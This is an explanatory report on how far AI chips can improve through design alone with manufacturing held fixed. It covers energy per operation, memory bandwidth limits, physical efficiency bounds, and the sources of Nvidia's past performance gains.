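# How Much AI Chips Can Improve Without New Manufacturing Processes or New Fabs

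## What stays fixed and what chip designers can still change

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, laid out to do the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The supply of computing power for AI grows when factories learn to make smaller and more efficient transistors, when companies build more factories, and when designers find better ways to arrange the transistors that factories can already make. These usually happen together, so it is hard to tell how much designers could achieve if manufacturing did not change.

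People who forecast AI progress ask how much designers can improve chips because manufacturing is slow to change. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new manufacturing process now takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume. A new design for an existing process can often go into production without that wait. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI systems might speed up their own development, therefore treats better chips and more chip factories as separate feedback loops. Its "chip technology" includes research on new processes and factory machines as well as chip design.

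### How a chip comes about

Architects first choose the chip's architecture, which is how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit next to them and how data will travel between the two. Engineers then write the architecture out as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies which values move where at each tick of the chip's clock. In circuit design, they use software tools to turn that code into logic gates and wires with exact positions, trading off power, performance and area (PPA). The finished design then goes to the factory, or fab, a step called tape-out. Design needs little equipment compared with the later stages, yet the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* puts design at about half of the value added in the supply chain.

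At the fab, the design becomes a set of masks, which work like stencils. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, shrinks the pattern onto a light-sensitive silicon wafer, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, according to *Lithography principles* by the Dutch machine builder ASML. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which have to line up with nanometre precision. ASML's *How microchips are made* puts the process from design to mass production at hundreds of steps and up to four months. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as the typical time from register-transfer level (RTL) code to working silicon. The two figures are consistent if ASML's four months begin later, with a finished design.

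A wafer holds dozens of large AI chips, a few of which are ruined by defects. Each good chip goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the neural network's numbers and feed them to the chip's arithmetic units. The memory is made in other fabs with a different process.

Hardly any company does all of this. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is "fabless", meaning it designs chips but owns no fabs. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, and it buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). TSMC also offers CoWoS, the packaging technology that joins logic chips to HBM in Nvidia's products. Further up the supply chain, ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers and cost more than $150 million each, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on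 the machine that prints microchips* (2025).

Chip designers can build many different products with the same manufacturing process. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 products with 305 distinct technologies, an average of about 40 products per technology.

### Three versions of "fixed"

"No new manufacturing" can mean several things, and how much designers could improve AI chips depends on which one is meant.

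**(a) The full freeze** holds the logic process, the memory process, packaging and wafer capacity constant. Wafer capacity is the number of wafers per month that existing fabs can produce on a given process. Fabs keep tuning a process long after its launch, so a full freeze also has to fix one variant of it. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes N4, an enhanced version of its 5 nm process, followed by N4P with a further performance boost, N4X for the highest clock speeds and N4C with denser components and a simpler production flow. A full freeze also rules out faster machines. In ASML's *Strategic report*, chief executive Christophe Fouquet puts the company's newer EUV model at 230 wafers an hour, against 160 for the previous one. AI's share of the wafers has to stay constant too, since AI companies could otherwise get more chips by outbidding phone makers. Smartphones still brought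 in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

**(b) The logic freeze.** Only the logic process and its wafer capacity are frozen, while memory and packaging keep improving. This case is realistic because memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the chip, does not depend on the newest transistors. *Defying Moore* mentions that circuits for connecting to HBM2, an earlier generation of high-bandwidth memory, exist even on a 16 nm process. Nvidia has announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on next-generation memory, and TSMC expected products with larger CoWoS packages to enter volume production in 2026. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data could gain a lot from better memory and packaging, even with the same logic design.

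**(c) The construction freeze.** Nobody builds new fabs, but owners may refit existing ones for newer processes. TSMC already does this. Wei told investors that the company was converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips in Taiwan, shifting capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, and getting more wafers from its existing fabs. Transistors would therefore keep improving for some years under this freeze, and design would account for only part of the improvement in chips.

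From here on, "fixed" means the full freeze, version (a), unless otherwise stated. It is the strictest of the three versions and the clearest test of what design can do.

### Where new computing power comes from

A simple identity shows where designers can act:

*new compute per year = wafers × working chips per wafer × peak performance per chip × share of peak achieved*

Peak performance is the number of operations per second a chip would do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. In a made-up example with round numbers, 100,000 wafers a year with 60 working chips each give 6 million chips. If each chip has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in real work, the year's production adds 4.8 × 10²¹ useful operations per second.

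| Factor | Who controls it | Under the full freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Fab owners | Constant |
| Working chips per wafer | Designers choose the chip's size and can build in spare parts; the fab determines how many defects there are | Designers can still raise it |
| Peak performance per chip | Designers, within the limits of the transistors and the power supply | Designers can still raise it |
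| Share of peak achieved | Designers and programmers together | Both can still raise it |

The two middle factors trade off against each other. Halving a chip's area roughly doubles the number of chips on a wafer but roughly halves each chip's peak performance, so only their product, peak performance per wafer, shows whether a design has improved.

The last factor leaves more room for improvement than one might expect. *Defying Moore* sorted the running time of several neural networks by what limited the chip's speed. On Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, training the image classifier ResNet-50 spent 43% of its time on operations limited by arithmetic, 26% on those limited by memory bandwidth and 30% on those limited by other delays. For the language model BERT, the shares were 73%, 17% and 9%. The study counted an operation as limited by arithmetic even if it kept only a little over 20% of the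 chip's matrix units in use. Both models are older and smaller than today's, and the shares will differ for current ones. Still, the results show why a designer might do better by adding on-chip memory or moving data more efficiently than by adding arithmetic units that would sit idle.

The identity gives the compute added each year. Installed compute, the total capacity of all AI chips in use, responds more slowly to better designs, because a design twice as good doubles what next year's wafers add but doesn't improve the chips already in data centres.

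### Per joule, per wafer and per dollar

How much a chip has improved also depends on whether its performance is measured per joule, per wafer or per dollar. Performance per joule is the amount of computing a chip does for each unit of energy, and it matters most to a data centre that cannot get more electricity. Performance per wafer matters most when fabs cannot produce more wafers. Buyers look at performance per dollar, which changes with prices and profit margins even when the chip stays the same.

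The three can disagree about which of two chips is better. *Defying Moore* has estimates of how the same circuit changes from one process to another. Going from 12 nm to 5 nm shrinks its area to 0.22 and its power to 0.43 of the original, while the price of a wafer rises 2.11-fold. Suppose one team moves a general-purpose chip to 5 nm. Another team stays at 12 nm and specialises its chip, giving up generality so that a narrower set of computations needs only a third of the area and a third of the power. (The factor of a third is invented, for the sake of the example.) At equal clock speeds the result is this:

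| Compared with the general chip at 12 nm | Work per joule | Work per wafer | Work per dollar spent on wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chip at 5 nm | 2.3 times | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Specialised chip at 12 nm | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |

The specialised chip uses less energy and has a lower wafer cost, but the 5 nm chip delivers more output per wafer. Including memory, packaging and cooling would change the dollar figures again.

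Two chips made on the same process can also rank differently depending on whether they are compared by work per joule or work per wafer. Running a chip at a lower voltage and clock speed increases work per joule but reduces work per wafer. Conversely, a design that doubles output per wafer by drawing twice the power is no more energy-efficient. A design-only gain, meaning an improvement that needs no change in the process or in wafer capacity, is therefore best stated both per joule and per wafer.

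### Where chip design ends and software begins

Programs differ enormously in how well they use a chip. *ASIC Technology* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, repeats a well-known demonstration by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, who multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one unchanged machine. Rewriting the program from Python into C made it 47 times as fast. Splitting the work across the processor's cores made it 366 times as fast as the Python version, and keeping data close to the cores that needed them made it 6,727 times as fast. The fastest version, which also used the processor's special instructions, ran almost 63,000 times as fast as the Python version.

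AI code has far less room for improvement than naive Python, but the example shows how easily a comparison of two chips can become a comparison of two programs. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and a new chip normally comes with new code written for it. A workable rule is to count an improvement as software if chips already in use could get it through an update, and as chip design if it needs a new tape-out.

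Number formats are hard to place on either side of that line. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits mean smaller multiplying circuits and less data to move, so a chip can do more operations with the same silicon and memory. *Defying Moore* points out that these benefits do not depend on the manufacturing process. They would remain under a full freeze. But four bits can represent only sixteen values, and the people who train and convert models have to make the neural network tolerate such coarse rounding. The new circuits need a tape-out, so they count as chip design, but only models that keep their accuracy in the smaller format benefit from them. Comparing one chip's FP4 peak performance with an older chip's FP16 peak mixes the gain from the smaller format with the effects of every other change between the two chips.

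### Two questions about speeding up research

Suppose AI systems took over most chip design and did it far faster than people do. Could design support a speed-up that large? The question can mean two things, and the answers can differ.

The first is whether there is enough left to discover. Designers on a fixed process have limited headroom, the factor by which a measure can still improve before it reaches a limit. If they normally double performance per wafer every two years and a tenfold gain remains (both numbers are made up), they would use up that gain in about six and a half years. With research running thirty times as fast, they would use it up in under three months, while production can take four. Much faster research would then be held up by the fab's delays almost at once, and would run out of headroom soon afterwards.

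The second question is whether the extra compute would speed up AI research by much. Better chips allow more experiments, larger training runs and more AI systems working as researchers. But ten times the compute may bring much less than ten times the progress, for instance if each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. The answer depends on how AI research works, and chip designers can't learn that from improving chips.

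## What physics allows on a fixed manufacturing process

A chip switches a transistor or sends a bit down a wire by charging a small capacitance and then discharging it, which turns nearly all the energy used into heat. Each cycle uses energy roughly equal to the capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. The manufacturing process determines the capacitance of every transistor and every millimetre of wire, and the voltages at which the transistors work. Designers decide how many transistors switch for each useful operation and how far the data travel. How much energy they can save on a fixed process depends on how much of it comes from those two choices.

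### Energy per operation

Moving data usually takes more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists about 150 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and 600 fJ for sending a single bit across a chip. Sending a 16-bit number across the chip therefore uses about as much energy as 64 operations. Leakage, the current that flows through switched-off transistors, uses little energy by comparison.

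Measurements on AI chips show the same pattern. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) modelled the energy use of language models on Nvidia's A100 with the constants below. These come from microbenchmarks, small test programs that exercise one part of a chip at a time. A picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 fJ.

| Operation on an A100 | Energy | Relative to one matrix operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
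| One 16-bit operation in a general-purpose vector unit | 12.97 pJ | 19 |
| Reading a byte from shared memory, close to the arithmetic units | 12.72 pJ | 18 |
| Reading a byte from the L2 cache, which serves the whole chip | 37.68 pJ | 54 |
| Reading a byte from off-chip memory (HBM) | 104.88 pJ | 150 |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per matrix operation and about 93 pJ per byte of HBM access for the H100, Nvidia's next generation. Energy per matrix operation fell 26% from the previous generation, but energy per byte of memory access fell only 11%, even though the H100 also had a newer logic process.

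The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that off-chip memory uses roughly 100 times as much energy per byte as on-chip memory, while the A100's constants give a ratio of 3 to 8. Both can be right, because "on-chip memory" covers anything from a tiny store beside a multiplier to a 40-megabyte cache on the far side of the chip, and most of the difference comes from how far the data travels. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), the memory cells themselves use little more energy than logic circuits, and memory's high energy use comes from moving data between the cells and the outside.

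Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, found signs of this inside the memory too. In their tests of 36 HBM2 chips, reading from the sections that probably have the longest internal wires drew 8.1% more current than reading from the others. Data patterns that made the internal wires flip between 0 and 1 drew 29.4% more current on average than patterns that left them unchanged. In three of Nvidia's H200 systems, the memory used up to 248 W of a 700 W budget.

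Chip designers could still reduce some of the energy used to read HBM. Karfakis and colleagues attribute 8.5 pJ of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit to overhead on the processor and 4.6 pJ to the memory. A better layout could reduce the processor overhead without any change to the memory.

### The energy of one token

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which engineers call decoding. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model has 8 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each new token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations. In a 16-bit format the weights fill 16 gigabytes, several hundred times the A100's L2 cache, so the chip has to fetch them from HBM for each decoding step.

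Serving many users at once spreads that cost, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for the whole batch. It can't share the key-value (KV) cache, a record of the earlier tokens in each user's conversation. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express this as

*bytes read per token = weight bytes ÷ batch size + KV bytes per token of context × context length*

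They combined these bytes (plus a small term for writing to the cache) with the time per token to predict energy use. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the predictions came within 3.73% of the average measured energy in every condition held back for testing.

Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 kilobytes of KV cache per token of context. With 1,000 tokens of context and the A100 constants above, one new token costs the following, in millijoules:

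| Batch size | Weights from HBM | KV cache from HBM | On-chip memory | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,678 | 14 | 813 | 11 | 2,516 |
| 32 | 52 | 14 | 32 | 11 | 109 |
| 128 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 51 |

The on-chip column counts each byte as passing once through the L2 cache and once through shared memory, which is the minimum, and the table excludes idle power. Small batches also waste arithmetic, because the matrix units work on fixed-size blocks and fill the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that the A100 performed up to 64 times as many operations as it needed on this model. This padding used up to 20.5% of the energy that varied with the work.

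Off-chip memory accounts for more than half of the energy per token at every batch size in the table. If arithmetic used no energy, each token would take 10% less energy at a batch size of 32 and 22% less at 128. Training and processing a user's prompt both use each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic accounts for a much larger share of their energy.

### The roofline model

Memory limits speed as well as energy. The roofline model describes this with one formula:

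*attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

A graph of attainable speed against operations per byte rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Memory bandwidth limits programs on the slope, arithmetic speed limits those on the flat part, and the two limits are equal at the corner.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Google's AI chips. Ironwood, from 2025, has a 16-bit peak of 2,307 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 7.3 terabytes per second, so its corner is at 316 operations per byte. The corner for TPU v2, from 2017, was at 66. Peak arithmetic speed grew about 50-fold between the two chips, but bandwidth grew only about 10-fold, so a program now has to do about five times as many operations per byte to keep the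 arithmetic units busy.

Decoding falls well short of that. For a single user, Llama-3.1-8B performs two operations for each two-byte weight, or one per byte, which limits Ironwood to at most 7.3 trillion operations per second, 0.3% of its peak. A batch of 32 users with 1,000 tokens of context each raises this to about 25 operations per byte, or 8% of peak. Larger batches bring diminishing gains because each user adds to the KV cache. Even an infinite batch would reach about 120 operations per byte, or about 40% of peak.

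Under the full freeze, the bandwidth of each memory stack does not increase. Past chips benefited from large increases. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a stack delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026, a 16-fold increase. Without such increases, a design that reads its weights from HBM reaches a maximum decoding speed that adding multipliers cannot raise. Decoding can then get faster only if the program needs fewer bytes per token or the chip keeps more of those bytes close to the multipliers.

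Keeping the weights on the chip takes a lot of silicon. Ironwood has 128 mebibytes of on-chip vector memory, so the 16-bit weights of this small model would fill the vector memories of about 120 chips. Ma and Patterson write that the companies Cerebras and Groq filled large chips with memory to avoid HBM, but language models became too large for this memory and both companies later had to add external memory. Chips that build the weights into their circuits avoid reading them from memory altogether, but they give up generality.

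Faster arithmetic can still help indirectly. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 144 A100-class chips decoding DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, with a minimum speed for each user. With the batch size and division of work held fixed, doubling either arithmetic speed or bandwidth saved at most 6% of the energy per token. When they chose both settings anew for each variant, doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling bandwidth saved 26%, because the faster chips could handle larger batches while still meeting the minimum speed, which reduced the bytes moved per token.

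Energy has its own version of the roofline, which Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, write as

*operations per joule = 1 ÷ (energy per operation + energy per byte ÷ operations per byte)*

with one such memory term for each level of memory. A chip can fetch data while it calculates, so the slower activity hides the time of the faster one. It can't hide energy that way, and the terms add up. A program may therefore be limited by arithmetic in speed while most of its energy still goes to memory. Among the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured, some took the same time to within 10% and yet differed up to 6.6-fold in energy.

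### The 200-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues tried to find out how many operations per joule chips of the present kind could ever do. By that they mean digital CMOS chips, in which transistors switch irreversibly (the charge is lost as heat) and memory is separate from logic. The study leaves out analogue circuits, optical links, computing inside memory and carbon nanotubes. It also treats leakage as negligible, so that the energy of one operation has two parts:

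*energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

The estimate uses a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, taken from earlier theoretical work. The number of switches comes from a circuit diagram. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, there are 30 switches per cycle. Control logic and other overhead could raise this to 3,000.

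The second part uses the same range of 30 to 3,000 for the number of wires. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in over a decade, and its range runs from today's value down to a tenth of that. Wire length ranges from 190 nanometres down to 12.5, assuming that wires shrink along with transistors. Voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 V.

They then drew values at random from these ranges thousands of times, spreading the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale and allowing for correlations between the terms. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, and divided by 16. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of about five either way, or from about 40 to 1,000 times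 the H100's figure.

Most of this improvement would need a new process. Ho and colleagues also give rough values for the H100, assuming a 1 V supply and that one in ten transistors switches each cycle. Comparing those values with the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges shows where the gain in wire energy would come from.

| Term | H100, roughly | Midpoint of range | Improvement | What it would take |
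|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 200 picofarads | 63 picofarads | 3.2-fold | New insulators or wire shapes |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9-fold | Mostly smaller transistors |
| Voltage squared | 1 V² | 0.06 V² | 17-fold | Transistors that work well at low voltage |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 925 | 300 | 3.1-fold | Leaner circuits |

These factors multiply to about 800. The product falls to about 200 after accounting for the transistors' own energy and for unlucky combinations in the simulation. The first part of the formula divides in the same way, into the energy per switch, which depends on the transistor, and the number of switches, which depends on the circuit.

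Only the last row is clearly under designers' control. It contributes about 3-fold at the midpoint and would contribute about 30-fold at the most optimistic end of the range, with 30 wires per operation. Designers can also lower the voltage somewhat on an existing process, but the chip then runs slower. The model uses wire lengths from inside an arithmetic unit, which Ho and colleagues treat as representative, so it leaves out the energy of fetching a weight from HBM, which is most of the energy used in decoding.

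Since 2023, chips have achieved little of the 200-fold gain in the central estimate. Jouppi and colleagues report that performance per watt rose 29.3-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, but they count 8-bit operations for Ironwood and 16-bit operations for TPU v2, which has no 8-bit mode. The rise is about half that if 16-bit operations are counted for both. With TPU v2's rated power of 280 W, this implies that Ironwood does about 2.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, about 1.7 times as many as the H100. A further gain of roughly 120-fold therefore remains under the central estimate.

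### Landauer's limit

A much lower floor on energy comes from thermodynamics. A bit that may be either 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0 whatever it was before removes that entropy from the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at a temperature *T* that means giving off heat of at least

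*E = kT* ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT* without the factor ln 2. Their estimate rests on much larger switching energies, so the difference hardly affects it.) The H100 uses about 0.7 pJ per operation at its peak, about 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

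Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the limit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate steps makes about 10 erasures per operation, which puts the maximum at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's figure is roughly 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten). The essay gives this as "~6". It also gives a lower figure of about 2 OOMs for the current paradigm, which is the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues.

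Neither figure measures how much chips could improve through design alone, because Forethought counts manufacturing research as part of chip technology. The industry would need the smaller transistors, lower voltages and better insulators in the table above to achieve the 2 orders of magnitude.

The 6 OOMs depend on switches that nobody makes, which would have to work close to the energy of random thermal motion. Ho and colleagues expect that storing a bit reliably in that range takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. The count of 10 erasures is also very low for ordinary logic, since even a 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, most of which discard information. The calculation also leaves out wires and memory. Both figures are per joule, so they don't show how much computing a wafer could deliver.

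### Fewer bits and shorter distances

On a fixed process, designers can still reduce the number of bits per value, the distance data travel, and the voltage. Using fewer bits brought large gains in past chips. For Llama-3.1-8B with a batch of 32, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights would cut the energy per token from 109 to about 43 millijoules, if arithmetic energy fell 4-fold and the KV cache stayed at 16 bits. If the KV cache also used 4 bits, the total would fall to 27 millijoules. Bytes per token drop by the same factor, so the chip also decodes faster with the same memory.

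Ho and colleagues' rule that energy falls with the square of the number of bits implies that 4-bit arithmetic would use one-sixteenth the energy of 16-bit arithmetic. The rule would allow a 4-fold gain from 16 to 8 bits, but Ironwood's peak throughput only doubles. Control, wiring and memory traffic do not shrink with the square of the number of bits. The gains from reducing precision are also limited, because a weight that already has four bits can lose at most three more, and only if the model still works.

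Designers have shortened the distance data travels mainly by reusing it. Google's chips multiply matrices on a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each unit passes its numbers to its neighbour instead of sending them back to memory. Jouppi (2025) said in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that a 256-by-256 grid uses each fetched value more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than 10-fold. Today's leading AI chips already have similar matrix units, so most of the 10-fold saving has already been made.

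Chips could still save power by shortening the path to memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would make the power 2 to 3 times lower at the same bandwidth. That needs new memory products and packaging, so it is possible under the logic freeze but not under the full freeze. In Olgun and colleagues' model, HBM4 at its top speed uses practically the same energy per bit as today's HBM3E, unless manufacturers also choose lower voltages. If the memory process were frozen, chips would therefore miss out on a lot of bandwidth but perhaps not much efficiency.

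*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) plots energy per operation against the silicon area needed for a given speed. Designers can reduce the energy by using more area, but memory access limits how far it can fall. They can get past this limit only if the program hardly uses the outer levels of memory, which usually means changing the algorithm as well as the chip.

### Lower voltage when wafers are scarce

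Energy falls with the square of the voltage, but lowering the voltage also makes transistors switch more slowly. In a seminar on energy-efficient computing, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz said of voltage scaling that "we are just trading performance for energy". Each operation also loses more energy to leakage because it takes longer. How far the voltage can drop is disputed. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, a study that found a multiplier used the least energy at around 0.2 V, and another that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V, compared with about 0.7 V in current chips.

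If a company lowers the voltage of its chips from 0.7 to 0.5 V, energy per operation falls to (0.5 ÷ 0.7)² = 0.51 of what it was. Clock speed also falls, by an amount that depends on the transistors. This example assumes it halves.

| | 0.7 V | 0.5 V |
|---|---|---|
| Work per joule | 1 | 2 |
| Speed of each chip | 1 | 0.5 |
| Power of each chip | 1 | 0.26 |
| Total work from 100 wafers | 100 | 50 |
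| Total work from the power that 100 wafers of chips drew at 0.7 V | 100 | about 200, from about 390 wafers |

A company with plenty of chips and a fixed supply of electricity can double its computing by lowering the voltage, but it needs almost four times the silicon. If a company can get only 100 wafers, lowering the voltage halves its computing. Lower voltage therefore doesn't increase the supply of compute under the full freeze.

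The extra chip in the example above would also cost far more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000. Doing the same work with two chips and half the electricity would therefore cost about $61,500 instead of $33,000.

Chips whose speed is limited by memory are an exception. At a batch size of 32, most of the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, and the A100's L2 cache can deliver 4.3 terabytes per second while HBM supplies only about 2. If a lower voltage halved the speed and the energy of the arithmetic units and the on-chip memory, decoding could in principle continue at nearly the same rate with about 20% less energy per token. Ma and Patterson suggest a low clock speed and voltage for arithmetic stacked on memory for the same reason, since heat is hard to remove there.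 Lowering the voltage this way would not increase the number of tokens a wafer delivers.

It is harder to put an upper limit on how much more computation a wafer could do. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs up to about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier alone takes about 4,800 transistors. A chip of the same size containing only multipliers could therefore do about 30 times as many operations, but it would have no memory to supply them with data and no circuits to control them.

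A chip with 30 times the H100's peak throughput would also overheat. At 150 fJ per operation, its arithmetic alone would draw about 4,500 W, over six times the H100's power rating. Large gains per wafer therefore also require less energy per operation. On a fixed process, those savings have to come mainly from using fewer bits per number, simplifying circuits and moving data shorter distances, since lowering the voltage would slow the chip down again.

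## Where the past gains in AI chips came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the improvement in the company's chips in a series of talks. He tracks the peak speed of one graphics processor (GPU) at inference, which means running a trained neural network. The K20X of 2012, designed for graphics and scientific computing, could do 3.94 trillion operations per second. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) put the H100 at 4,000 trillion, a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200 at 20,000 trillion, a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. Dally gave the same explanation for the 5,000-fold gain in a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

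| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (fewer bits per number) | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions (many operations per command) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Product without process and die size | 400 | 800 |

Nvidia's B200 GPU consists of two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print. Joining two dies doubles the chip's speed but doesn't increase the computing power a wafer can provide. Excluding the gains from die size and process leaves an 800-fold gain from design alone. On a logarithmic scale, design accounts for 79% of the total gain, process for 13%, and die size for 8%.

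The figure of 800 is probably too high, because Dally measures the process by performance per watt and everything else by speed. His 2024 slides list a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies the chip's power rose about fourfold. Dividing 1,250 by the process factor of 3 gives a gain from design of about 420-fold per joule.

The manufacturing process contributed much more than a 3-fold gain per wafer. According to Dally, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. Circuits shrink in both directions, so nearly nine times as many could fit in the same area. One B200 die is about 2,500 times as fast as the K20X, and dividing by nine leaves a gain of about 280-fold from design, ignoring any difference in size between the two dies. Whether designers could repeat such a large gain depends on how much more improvement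 each of its sources can provide.

### Instruction overhead

Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this at about 30 pJ on an old 45 nm process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 pJ, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia reduced the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more. The matrix instruction it introduced in 2017 multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third, so one instruction's overhead covers 128 operations.

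| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead, relative to the arithmetic | Gain from removing all of the overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 21-fold |
| Four multiply-adds (dot product) | 6 pJ | 500% | 6-fold |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 22% | 1.22-fold |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 16% | 1.16-fold |
| GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2026 | – | 11% | 1.11-fold |

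The energy per operation, including overhead, falls from about 16 pJ in the first row to about 1 pJ for the 16-bit matrix instruction. This roughly 15-fold drop is close to the 12.5-fold gain in Dally's breakdown. Designers cannot repeat it, because even a chip with no instructions at all would save only a tenth of the energy that today's GPUs spend on matrix arithmetic and its overhead. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, Dally describes GPUs with these instructions as being "as efficient as dedicated accelerators", and his figures support that claim for this one source of waste.

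The overhead figures leave out most of the energy for moving data between the chip's memories. According to Dally's 2023 slides, an experimental AI chip from Nvidia's research group used 47% of its energy for arithmetic and the rest for on-chip buffers and data movement. Eliminating everything except the arithmetic would make that chip about 2.1 times as efficient. Nvidia is already reducing data movement by building larger grids of multipliers, like the systolic arrays in Google's chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball believe the grids grew from 32-by-32 in the H100's generation to 64-by-64 in the B200's (*NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025). Larger grids are harder to program, and a defect disables a larger part of the chip.

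### Number formats below four bits

Dally attributes the largest gain, 32-fold, to number formats shrinking from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. If the energy used by a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits, those three halvings would give a 64-fold gain.

Peak speeds on a single chip rise more slowly as numbers get shorter. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so the peak only doubles each time the number of bits halves. Ironwood's peak follows the same pattern. If that pattern continued, 2-bit numbers would double the 4-bit peak and 1-bit numbers would quadruple it.

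Nvidia needed two techniques to make four-bit numbers accurate enough to use. Its NVFP4 format gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so that a group of small values can use the format's whole range. The scale factors add half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. The second technique, clipping, cuts off rare extreme values so that the available codes can represent the common values more precisely. Dally says clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

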